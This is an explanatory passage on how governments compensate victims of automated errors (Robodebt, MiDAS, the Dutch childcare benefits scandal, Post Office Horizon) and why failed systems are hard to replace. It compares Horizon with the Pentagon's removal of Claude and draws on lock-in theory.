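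People who paid some of a false debt can get A$1,750 without any evidence, because the government's records already prove their claim. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anybody with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric injury at A$50,000.

Yet only people who registered get anything from the new settlement. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to those affected in November 2025 and that about 125,000 people registered. That is fewer than three in ten of the people with unlawful debts. Paying A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who had handed over money would have cost A$667 million, so the settlement could cover A$1,750 each only because most of them did not register.

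In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* scheduled the last fixed payments for March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028, so someone wrongly billed in 2016 could wait twelve years for an individual payment.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had already made nearly the same mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had worked while claiming benefits. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire. Failing to answer, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the program could start seizing tax refunds and wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District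 of Michigan found that the forms had not given people adequate notice that they were accused of fraud.

After stopping the automatic findings, the agency reviewed 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
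| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators' lower rate suggests that they caught some errors, although the program may have sent them stronger cases. They also missed a great many. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that, partway through the review of their cases, 72% of the reversals had the same cause. The agency had taken the wages an employer reported for a quarter and averaged them over its weeks. Staff had been involved in all of these cases. Robodebt made the same error, but averaged income over a longer period.

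A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Records can show an overpayment, but they provide little evidence of intent. The officials who set up MiDAS chose to treat an unanswered form as evidence of dishonesty. A federal appeals court later held that the agency's supervisors were not liable because they had not broken any clearly established law.

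Michigan's review is the best evidence that uniform errors are easier to undo. The agency did not wait for victims to apply. It finished the review within two years of switching off the automatic findings and refunded $20.8 million. By February 2019, only about 500 people still had refunds to collect, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

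The state gave refunds to nearly everyone it owed them to, but people had to sue for anything more. In January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported, which averages $6,250 each before legal fees. The recipients were about one in twelve of the roughly 40,000 people the agency had first estimated were affected. Most of those affected were too late to claim damages, because Michigan's Supreme Court had ruled that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of losing their money.

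### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance toward the cost of childcare and pay part of the bill themselves. For years the tax authority reclaimed the whole allowance over small faults in the paperwork. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,800, and a mother could prove payment of only €1,000 of her €1,200 share. A proportionate correction would have been a few hundred euros at most. The authority could demand all €10,800. If it decided that she had acted deliberately, it also refused her a normal repayment plan.

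From 2013, a risk model that learned from past cases scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials, not the model, stopped allowances, sometimes for every client of a childcare agency they suspected of fraud. The country's highest administrative court upheld the officials' all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

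Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now in charge of the compensation, was a legal adviser at the authority in March 2017. That month she wrote a memo telling her superiors that the authority had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it.

Her ministry can't produce a list of victims from its records, because the harm lay in how officials had treated each family. So parents had to apply, and about 69,500 did by the deadline at the end of 2023. Assessors use five criteria to decide whether officials were biased against a parent, such as whether somebody stopped the allowance without looking at the individual case. According to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers to parliament, the ministry recognized 43,753 parents as victims. It recognized about a third of them, 14,805, only after a full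 assessment reversed a rejection from a quick first check.

Recognized parents receive at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but these claims have overwhelmed the system. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied, and the ministry expected 26,000. The committee that originally assessed the claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, Palmen wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The ministry moved the waiting parents to two other routes. A foundation that runs one of them was completing about 300 claims a month in September and needed to complete 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would finish about 4,500 by the end of 2027, the government's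 target date, instead of about 10,000.

Court orders have not helped much. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 (79%). Each missed deadline can cost the state a penalty payment, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Court orders can't make an office with too few assessors decide cases faster, and they may only change whose case is decided next.

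The group of people with claims may also grow. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), in which three members of parliament asked the government for its response.

### The sub-postmasters

British sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall in their accounts. In 1999 it began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon had faults that could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, in the Scottish village of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was confirming a delivery of cash. Each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again, so Horizon showed the branch as £24,000 short.

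The Horizon software produced false figures, which people used to obtain convictions. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people for theft, fraud or false accounting, and other prosecutors brought the total to more than 900. Callers to its helpline have testified that staff told them nobody else had such problems. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known of faults and not told the courts. The Post Office did not tell the people already convicted, and it kept defending Horizon until a High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that the system had been unreliable.

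Unlike Robodebt's averaging, Horizon's faults affected only some branches on some days, so no search of the records could separate every false shortfall from a real one. Appeal judges had to consider each conviction separately, and by January 2024 they had overturned only about a hundred in a little over three years. At that rate, the rest would have taken about 25 more years.

Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which on May 24, 2024, quashed every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, without requiring anyone to appeal or prove innocence. The offense had to be of a relevant type, such as theft or false accounting, and the person had to have been working in a post office that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own law soon afterward.

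Some lawyers objected that Parliament was overruling the courts, and ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen. To reduce the risk of compensating them, applicants must sign a statement that they did not commit the crime. The Act also excluded people whose appeals had already failed, which left those who had appealed early and lost worse off than those who had never appealed.

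By July 31, 2026, about £1,666 million had gone to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Of 535 people who had made full claims over quashed convictions, 505 had settled. The largest scheme is for people who had paid to cover false shortfalls, and the number of claims it received by its deadline was a poor measure of the number of victims. It had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 since then, including 413 in the latest month. Sub-postmasters who used Capture, an older accounting program, have a separate scheme, which had paid out just over £8.5 million by the same date, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

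### The presumption that computers work

The Post Office won so many cases partly because of a rule of evidence. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this had become impractical as computers grew more complex. Parliament repealed the requirement, and the courts returned to the older presumption just as Horizon was reaching post offices around the country.

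Although the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, in practice it doesn't have to prove anything about the computer until the defendant finds some evidence of a fault, and the best evidence is in error logs that the other side holds. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, was accused of stealing £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon data, and her expert could suggest ways the system might have failed but could not show that it had. Shortly before her trial in 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault affecting about 60 branches. The jury did not hear about it and convicted her. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal cleared her in 2021.

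The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake. A program can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach court. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters cause another 14, half of the unexplained shortfalls are false, even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right. The court needs to know how often a shortfall like the one before it is a computer error, which can't be worked out from the software's general reliability alone.

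The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults, error logs and security audits. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began consulting on changes to the presumption. It suggested exempting everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs from any change, because requiring proof for every phone and camera would bring back the old problem. The consultation closed in April 2025 with the presumption still in force.

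### How far the records help

| | People harmed | First errors to official admission | How the state found them | Paid | Outstanding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 433,000 | 4 years | Records for refunds, registration for damages | Refunds and A$112 million | Most of A$475 million |
| MiDAS | Nearly 40,000 | About 3 years | Records for refunds, a lawsuit for damages | $20.8 million and $20 million | No further damages for most |
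| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 parents recognized | Up to 14 years | Applications | About €1.7 billion in basic compensation | Most of 20,000 claims for extra losses |
| Sub-postmasters | More than 13,300 paid | 20 years | Applications, and an Act for convictions | £1,666 million | About 2,400 claims |

Records were most useful where the error was a fixed calculation and the loss was money the government had taken. Australia and Michigan could identify and repay the people affected without hearing from them. Records were much less useful in the Netherlands and Britain, where the state had to find out how an official had behaved or whether a particular shortfall was real.

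The same error has different consequences for different people. Of two Australians with the same false debt of A$5,000, one could have paid it from savings and the other could have lost their home over it, and the agency's database doesn't show which. Somebody has to hear each person's account and weigh the evidence. Scale makes a software repair efficient, but it slows compensation, because a program that made hundreds of thousands of decisions in a few years can produce more claims than any tribunal can hear in decades.

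Governments have mostly compensated people with flat payments. The main Post Office scheme has settled most of its claims this way, paying about £704 million in fixed sums to more than 9,300 people, or roughly £75,000 each. By the end of July, its appeals process, which assesses claims individually, had settled 26 of the 120 complete claims it had received.

Flat payments can cause the opposite error of compensating people who were not harmed. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 Dutch parents received €30,000 or more although they were not victims, as summarized in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If that is right, they make up nearly half of everyone the ministry recognized as victims, and the payments to them cost at least €600 million. NRC's sources, who had worked closely on the assessments,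 said that senior officials had ignored warnings and that the mistakes had delayed help for real victims.

Palmen called the story incorrect and incomplete. Some of the disputed cases involve parents who lost the allowance because they hadn't answered letters. Palmen argues that postal records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied, and that checking would mean assessing every family again. That is a fair reason not to reopen individual decisions, and it would be cruel to demand money back from these families a second time. But it doesn't show that NRC's estimate is wrong, and Palmen has ruled out reassessing the families, which is the only check that could show this.

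### When a person made the errors

Ordinary human misjudgments leave no list of the people they harmed. The employers who ignored Bertrand and Mullainathan's invented applicants presumably ignored real ones too, but nobody can say which. Nobody can identify the defendants who got longer sentences because they drew a harsh judge either, although those sentenced under the old crack rule could be identified. The Dutch payments may be slow, but most victims of scattered misjudgments get nothing, and many never learn that they had a claim.

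Still, human error can also leave a list of affected cases when one person worked on many of them and the work was recorded. Annie Dookhan, a chemist in a Massachusetts drug laboratory, admitted in 2012 that she had faked test results. The laboratory's records showed which samples she had handled. Reviewing the cases one by one was too slow, and in 2017 prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 of them at once, after the state's highest court told them to decide which convictions they could still defend. The British Act used a similar remedy for a software fault.

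An agency can also use a list against the people on it. After it came to light that a lawyer had bribed David Daugherty, the disability judge in West Virginia, the Social Security Administration searched its records for the lawyer's former clients. In 2015 it began to reconsider the benefits of well over a thousand of them. It disregarded medical reports that it believed were fraudulent and did not let the clients argue that their own were genuine. Hundreds lost their benefits before a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that they had been entitled to make that argument.

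## Replacing a system that has failed

In late 2026 British sub-postmasters were still keeping their accounts on Horizon, almost seven years after a High Court judge ruled that the system had been unreliable. The Pentagon took about seven months that same year to remove Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its classified networks. The people in charge of each system had said publicly that they wanted it gone. The two cases differed most in switching cost, which is everything an institution has to pay, rebuild, retrain and recertify to move to another system. When this cost is so high that an institution keeps a system despite known faults, the situation is called lock-in.

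Only Horizon had failed in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon dropped Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, so the case is evidence of how fast an agency can stop using a language model, but not of how well it can judge when it should stop.

### Why Horizon outlived the scandal

The Post Office signed its Horizon agreement with Fujitsu on July 28, 1999. Extensions have moved the end date from March 2023 to March 2024, then to 2025, 2026 and 2027. The Post Office awarded the extension to 2024 without competition, saying that only Fujitsu could provide the service. The latest extension costs £41 million. In the notice announcing it, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the Post Office warned that it might need another 6 to 12 months, which could keep Fujitsu in place until March 2028.

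The judge who condemned Horizon in 2019 thought the version in use since 2017 was far more robust than the earlier ones, which had helped to convict people. But in a 2024 YouGov survey for the public inquiry, more than half of the sub-postmasters who answered said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy in their accounts within the past year.

The Post Office had tried to leave Fujitsu before. In the mid-2010s it hired IBM to build a replacement for Horizon and then gave up, and it later abandoned an attempt to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centers to Amazon's cloud. Its most ambitious attempt was New Branch IT, or NBIT, a replacement that it would build and own. NBIT would have ended its dependence on Fujitsu, but building it required the Post Office to become a large software developer. Press reports in 2024 said the expected cost had risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion and that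 the project could be up to five years late.

The Post Office dropped NBIT shortly after its chair, Nigel Railton, announced a turnaround plan in November 2024, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. A month before the announcement, PublicTechnology (2024) reported that the Post Office was already planning three contracts, worth £120 million in total, to keep Horizon running and develop it further.

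The 2025 notice explains why Horizon is hard to replace. It combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, in one large program written in outdated versions of its programming languages. The Post Office could find similar products on the market, but none that met all its needs without a lot of extra development. A quick change would also disrupt branches, make the data hard to move, and force the Post Office to pay for two systems at once.

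The Post Office had an incentive to describe its position this way because it had left things late. It began looking for Fujitsu's successor in the summer of 2025, with only about nine months left on the contract. Still, NBIT's failure suggests that the technical obstacles were real.

British procurement rules also made it easy to keep the same supplier. A public body could extend a contract without competition if changing suppliers was impractical and the extra work was worth no more than half the original contract. The Post Office calculated that a £41 million extension was 4.8% of the original £846.7 million contract. But the limit applied to each extension separately. By the Post Office's figures, which allow for earlier changes and inflation, the contract's total value has reached £2,479 million, nearly three times the original.

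Replacing Horizon looks far more expensive than keeping it for another year. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* puts the two main replacement contracts at £492 million, or £410 million before tax. That is ten times what the Post Office is paying Fujitsu for the year to March 2027. The comparison exaggerates the cost of switching, because the new contracts also cover running Horizon in the meantime and operating its replacement afterward. But each year, the official who has to balance that year's budget will find it much easier to approve another extension.

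The Post Office did meet its latest deadline for choosing a successor. It had said it expected to appoint one by July 2026, and Wise (2026) reported in *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* that it chose Accenture and OneView Commerce on May 21. Both companies and a third supplier, Escher, had signed by August, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. OneView will supply the new software for branch counters. Accenture will build the system behind it, but first it has to take over the old one.

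The Post Office will therefore replace Fujitsu before it replaces Horizon. Under the plan in the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Fujitsu will transfer its knowledge, ways of working and "key people" to Accenture. Much of the knowledge about a program this old is in the heads of the people who maintain it, so the new operator needs some of the old operator's staff. It also needs legal access to the program. The Post Office signed its agreement with Fujitsu in 1999 but added a process for accessing some of Fujitsu's intellectual property only in 2021.

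When Accenture signed its contract, the Post Office had not yet agreed on a date for Fujitsu's departure. Sub-postmasters were told to expect no immediate changes. The contract for taking over Horizon was advertised to run until June 2031, with two optional years in case the transition took longer, so some branches may still be using Horizon more than thirty years after the first branches installed it.

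### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In July 2025, Anthropic announced a defense contract worth up to $200 million. Claude had already become the first language model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to search and summarize large amounts of intelligence and to write software. It was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps the military choose targets.

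The dispute was about who decides what the military may do with the model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. The Pentagon held that once the military buys a tool, its own standards and procedures determine how to use it, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

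Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a determination he formally made on March 3. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made September 2 the deadline.

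The case is still in the courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record justifying the government's actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and rejected Anthropic's claim that he was retaliating for its views on AI safety, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

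Few people who knew the system thought it would be easy to remove. Even before the ban, a Pentagon official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialized government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times after the designation, one contractor said recertifying the systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months, and Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one.

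Users were a second obstacle. They told Reuters that they preferred Claude to the alternatives, and one contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff put off the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Palantir would also have to rebuild the parts of Maven that depended on prompts and workflows developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool.

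The Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180-day deadline had passed eight days earlier. In October, roughly a month after the deadline, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

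| | Time from the March 6 order |
|---|---|
| Forecast: recertification, one contractor | "Months" |
| Forecast: certification of a new system, Saunders | 12 to 18 months |
| Deadline | 6 months |
| About 90% moved, according to Michael | 6 months |
| Use ended | About 7 months |

The forecasts of lengthy certification were too pessimistic for most of the work, and the resistance seems to have delayed the replacement by weeks at most. But accounts differ on the most sensitive part of the work. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk's summary of the BBC report (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

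Both statements could be true if the last 10% included other intelligence systems that supported the Iran operations, or if Palantir had changed the model in the standard version of Maven while some units kept older workflows. One side may also be wrong. Michael had an obvious interest in reporting that the removal was on schedule, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they saw.

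Other public statements don't settle the question. A Marine Corps colonel said in March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*), but the colonel was speaking for only one service. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but in both accounts Claude was gone by that date.

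The Pentagon exchanged one AI for another. Some staff temporarily went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel, but the plan was always to install other models, and Sankar says Maven's users can now choose among several. The military therefore showed that it could do without a particular supplier, but not that its analysts could do the same work without a language model. They may be less able to after two years of using one.

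There is also no published comparison of how often the old and new models make mistakes. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but speed and popularity are poor measures of accuracy. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Experienced users had learned which answers to check through months of trial and error, and they had to learn this again for the replacement.

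### The parts of the switching cost

| | Horizon | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Accounts of more than 11,500 branches | Data mostly in other systems; users lost prompts and workflows |
| Connections | Banking, government services, mail and retail in one old program | An addition to existing software |
| Substitutes | None without major development | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
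| Approval | Testing and introduction in phases | Security approval for classified networks |
| Retraining | Sub-postmasters and their staff nationwide | Staff who already used a chatbot |
| Pressure to leave | Wide agreement, but movable deadlines | An order from the president and a fixed date |

Records account for much of the difference. When the Post Office moves a branch to the new system, it has to transfer every balance correctly, because an error could create the kind of false shortfall that ruined people before. A language model doesn't keep an institution's accounts. Maven sends it text and gets text back, while the satellite images and reports stay in Maven and other databases, where they remain available even if the replacement model performs badly.

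This also explains why connecting a new model was fairly simple, as a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. According to the magazine, the hardest part was rewiring everything built around Claude. A prompt written for Claude may work less well with ChatGPT, so a programmer has to test and rewrite it, but can start from the old version. An instruction written for Horizon can't be expected to work in another accounting system.

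Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months may well have been sensible for replacing a whole system, but the Pentagon kept Maven and replaced only a component. If it had tried to replace Maven itself, the Horizon case would be a better guide to how long that would take.

The availability of substitutes probably mattered most. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban, and xAI had signed one shortly before. These companies had already spent billions of dollars developing general-purpose models for other customers, so the Pentagon didn't have to wait for anyone to build a replacement. On August 31 it also added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But no other organization does exactly what British post offices do, so no company had built a replacement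 for their system in advance.

Approval is harder to judge. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take many months, yet the new models were running on classified networks within half a year. The public record doesn't show whether reviewers worked faster because the president wanted it done, or checked less, which would mean that the Pentagon saved time by accepting more risk.

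Political pressure was necessary at the Pentagon because many users wanted to keep Claude. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Pressure alone would not have been enough to replace Horizon. If ministers had ordered the Post Office to remove it within 180 days, thousands of branches would have had no way to take payments or handle cash withdrawals. But a firm deadline set much earlier might have helped. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the continued use of Horizon reflected past underinvestment. In other words, previous managers and ministers kept putting off the expense.

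They could put it off because somebody else was paying for the errors. The time an institution needs to recover the cost of switching is

payback time = one-off cost of switching ÷ (yearly saving + yearly harm avoided)

Suppose an agency pays £40 million a year for an old system. A new one would cost £30 million a year to run, and the move would cost £200 million. If the agency considers only its own budget, it saves £10 million a year and takes 20 years to recover the cost of the move, which is longer than the new system is likely to last. Now suppose the old system also makes errors that cost the public £30 million a year, and the new one would avoid them. Counting that harm raises the saving to £40 million a year and cuts the payback time to 5 years, so switching is clearly worthwhile.

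The Post Office made sub-postmasters pay for Horizon's false shortfalls, so the errors cost it nothing until the courts intervened. Compensation turns some of that harm into a public expense, but by the time a government starts paying, the institution may have kept the system for many years when replacing it would have been worth the money.

### Systems dropped without a successor

Some institutions stop using a program and return the work to people, as the Dutch probation service did when it paused OxRec. The most extensive survey of such decisions is *Automating Public Services* (2022) by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or canceled. In about half of the cases, the agency acted partly because it doubted the system worked well enough. Protests,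 critical press reports and legal challenges were also common reasons, and many cancellations had more than one cause.

In 2017, for example, Illinois's child protection agency stopped using an ineffective program that estimated the danger to children reported to its hotline. The program had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but had failed to identify some children who did die. Staff could see both problems without knowing the formula, because nobody could respond urgently to that many warnings and the deaths were in the news.

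Legal pressure led the British Home Office to withdraw a program in 2020 that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green categories, partly by nationality. Campaigners had challenged it in court as discriminatory, and the department withdrew it before a judge could rule. In 2022 Oregon replaced a child welfare tool with a structured set of questions to guide hotline staff's decisions. It did so soon after the Associated Press reported concerns about a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, so evidence about one public body's tool may lead another to abandon its own.

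*The Fall of an Algorithm*, a paper by Nari Johnson and colleagues for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, examines 40 cases in which organizations, including companies and governments, abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It divides the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People often go back and forth between phases, for example when an organization denies the problem and its critics have to gather more evidence.

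The first two phases correspond to detection and diagnosis in the steps of correction, but the next two are about persuasion. Critics must publicize the harm and then argue with the organization that controls the algorithm, since usually only that organization can turn it off. A court or regulator can shorten the argument, but without one, the outcome depends on how much embarrassment or expense the organization will accept.

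Neither study measures how often institutions abandon faulty systems, because both started with systems that had already been dropped. Sixty-one cancellations would be a large share of 200 systems but a tiny share of 20,000, and nobody has a complete count of the systems governments have used. The cases researchers can find are also likely to be the ones that attracted publicity. A benefits office that quietly stopped using a useless tool, or quietly kept using it, may have left no public trace.

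Another reason the systems in these examples were easier to abandon than Horizon is that they sorted or scored cases that officials would then handle, so the work could continue without the software. Illinois still had hotline staff who knew how to assess a report, and the Home Office still had people who could decide on visas. Abandoning a system is more expensive if an agency has cut those jobs, since it then has to hire and train people before it can turn the program off.

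Human institutions can be just as hard to close. When Congress abolished federal parole for future offenses in 1984, it expected the US Parole Commission to shut down in 1992. But prisoners sentenced under the old law still needed someone to decide when to release them, so Congress kept postponing the closure. In the late 1990s it also put the Commission in charge of parole for prisoners from Washington, D.C. The Commission was still operating in the mid-2020s.

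Replacing officials can also be quick if others are ready to take over. In 2013 Camden, New Jersey, closed its police department and handed the work to a new county force. The county could start immediately because it hired many of the officers the city had just dismissed, for much the same reason that Accenture wants Fujitsu's key people. But this meant that many of the people whose work had prompted the change were still policing the city.

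## How correction gets harder as a system becomes entrenched

A system becomes entrenched as staff, law, budgets and other systems adapt to it, until removing it would disrupt them all. This can make a program harder to replace every year, even if the program itself never changes. A benefits office that has let a program decide cases for fifteen years may find that hardly anyone still knows how to decide them by hand. By contrast, Camden could replace its police department quickly because plenty of trained officers were looking for work.

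### Increasing returns

Economists attribute this entrenchment to increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, has diminishing returns because engineers build on the best sites first. Each new dam tends to cost more than the last, and other sources of power become competitive.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, used the typewriter keyboard as an example of increasing returns. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because most offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because most typists knew the layout. David believed that QWERTY had therefore prevailed over a better layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, arguing that the inventor of the main rival layout was involved in some of the tests that favored it. QWERTY is a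 good example of how a standard spreads, but it is weak evidence that a worse standard can prevail over a better one.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), W. Brian Arthur showed that a worse option can, in principle, win. To adapt his model to public agencies, suppose they are choosing between two pieces of benefits software, A and B. For half the agencies, A is worth 20 points and B is worth 15. For the other half, the figures are reversed. Each agency already using a program makes it worth 2 points more to the next buyer, because there are more trained staff to hire and earlier users have found some of the faults. The agencies buy one at a time, in random order.

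At first, each agency buys the program that suits it. But once A has three more users than B, its extra 6 points outweigh the 5-point preference of the agencies suited to B. Those agencies then buy A too, and no agency buys B again. On average, it takes nine purchases for one program to lead by three users, and A and B are equally likely to be that program.

Suppose somebody discovers a fault that makes A worth 10 points less to everyone. The effect on the next purchase depends on how far ahead A already is.

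| A's lead over B | Next purchase, no known fault | Next purchase, fault known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Whichever program suits the agency | B |
| 3 to 7 | A | Whichever program suits the agency |
| 8 or more | A | A |

No agency buys A if the fault comes to light at the start, but if A is already eight ahead by the time it does, every agency still buys A, even though the agencies as a group would have been better off if they had all chosen B.

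In Arthur's model, a few early buyers with the same preference are enough to cause lock-in, even when all buyers are rational and know what each program is worth when they buy it. But the model leaves out strategic pricing. In a real market, the vendor of program B could offer a discount to become competitive again.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a similar problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

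Some of the failures described earlier had early critics, even though the dilemma makes ignorance the main problem in the early years. Government lawyers had questioned Robodebt's averaging before the scheme began. Gijs van Dijck publicly criticized OxRec's neighborhood score two years after the tool came into use. In both cases, the people in charge heard the objection while change was still fairly easy and carried on, so better forecasting would not have helped much. The dilemma better fits OxRec's swapped formulas, which went unnoticed for seven years.

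### Courts and agencies harden too

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets. He started from four conditions that Arthur had identified, and the federal Sentencing Guidelines meet all of them:

- High set-up costs: Congress created a new agency, which took about three years to put the first Guidelines into effect.
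- Learning: judges, lawyers and probation officers got better at using the table with practice.
- Coordination: prosecutors, defense lawyers and appeal courts all worked from the same table, so a judge who used another method would have been hard to follow.
- Expectations: people expected the system to last, which made it worth learning.

None of this required software, and many experienced judges kept close to the Guidelines even after the Supreme Court made them advisory.

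Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that serious, avoidable lock-in is common in markets. If a better product would be profitable in the long run, investors can gain by funding it through its early losses. Pierson replied that this mechanism is much weaker in politics. Nobody can patent a better appeals procedure or raise venture capital for it, and courts don't lose customers to better courts. When a policy fails, it is often unclear which part of a complicated system was responsible. Politicians also tend to have short time horizons, and the rules of most political institutions favor the status quo.

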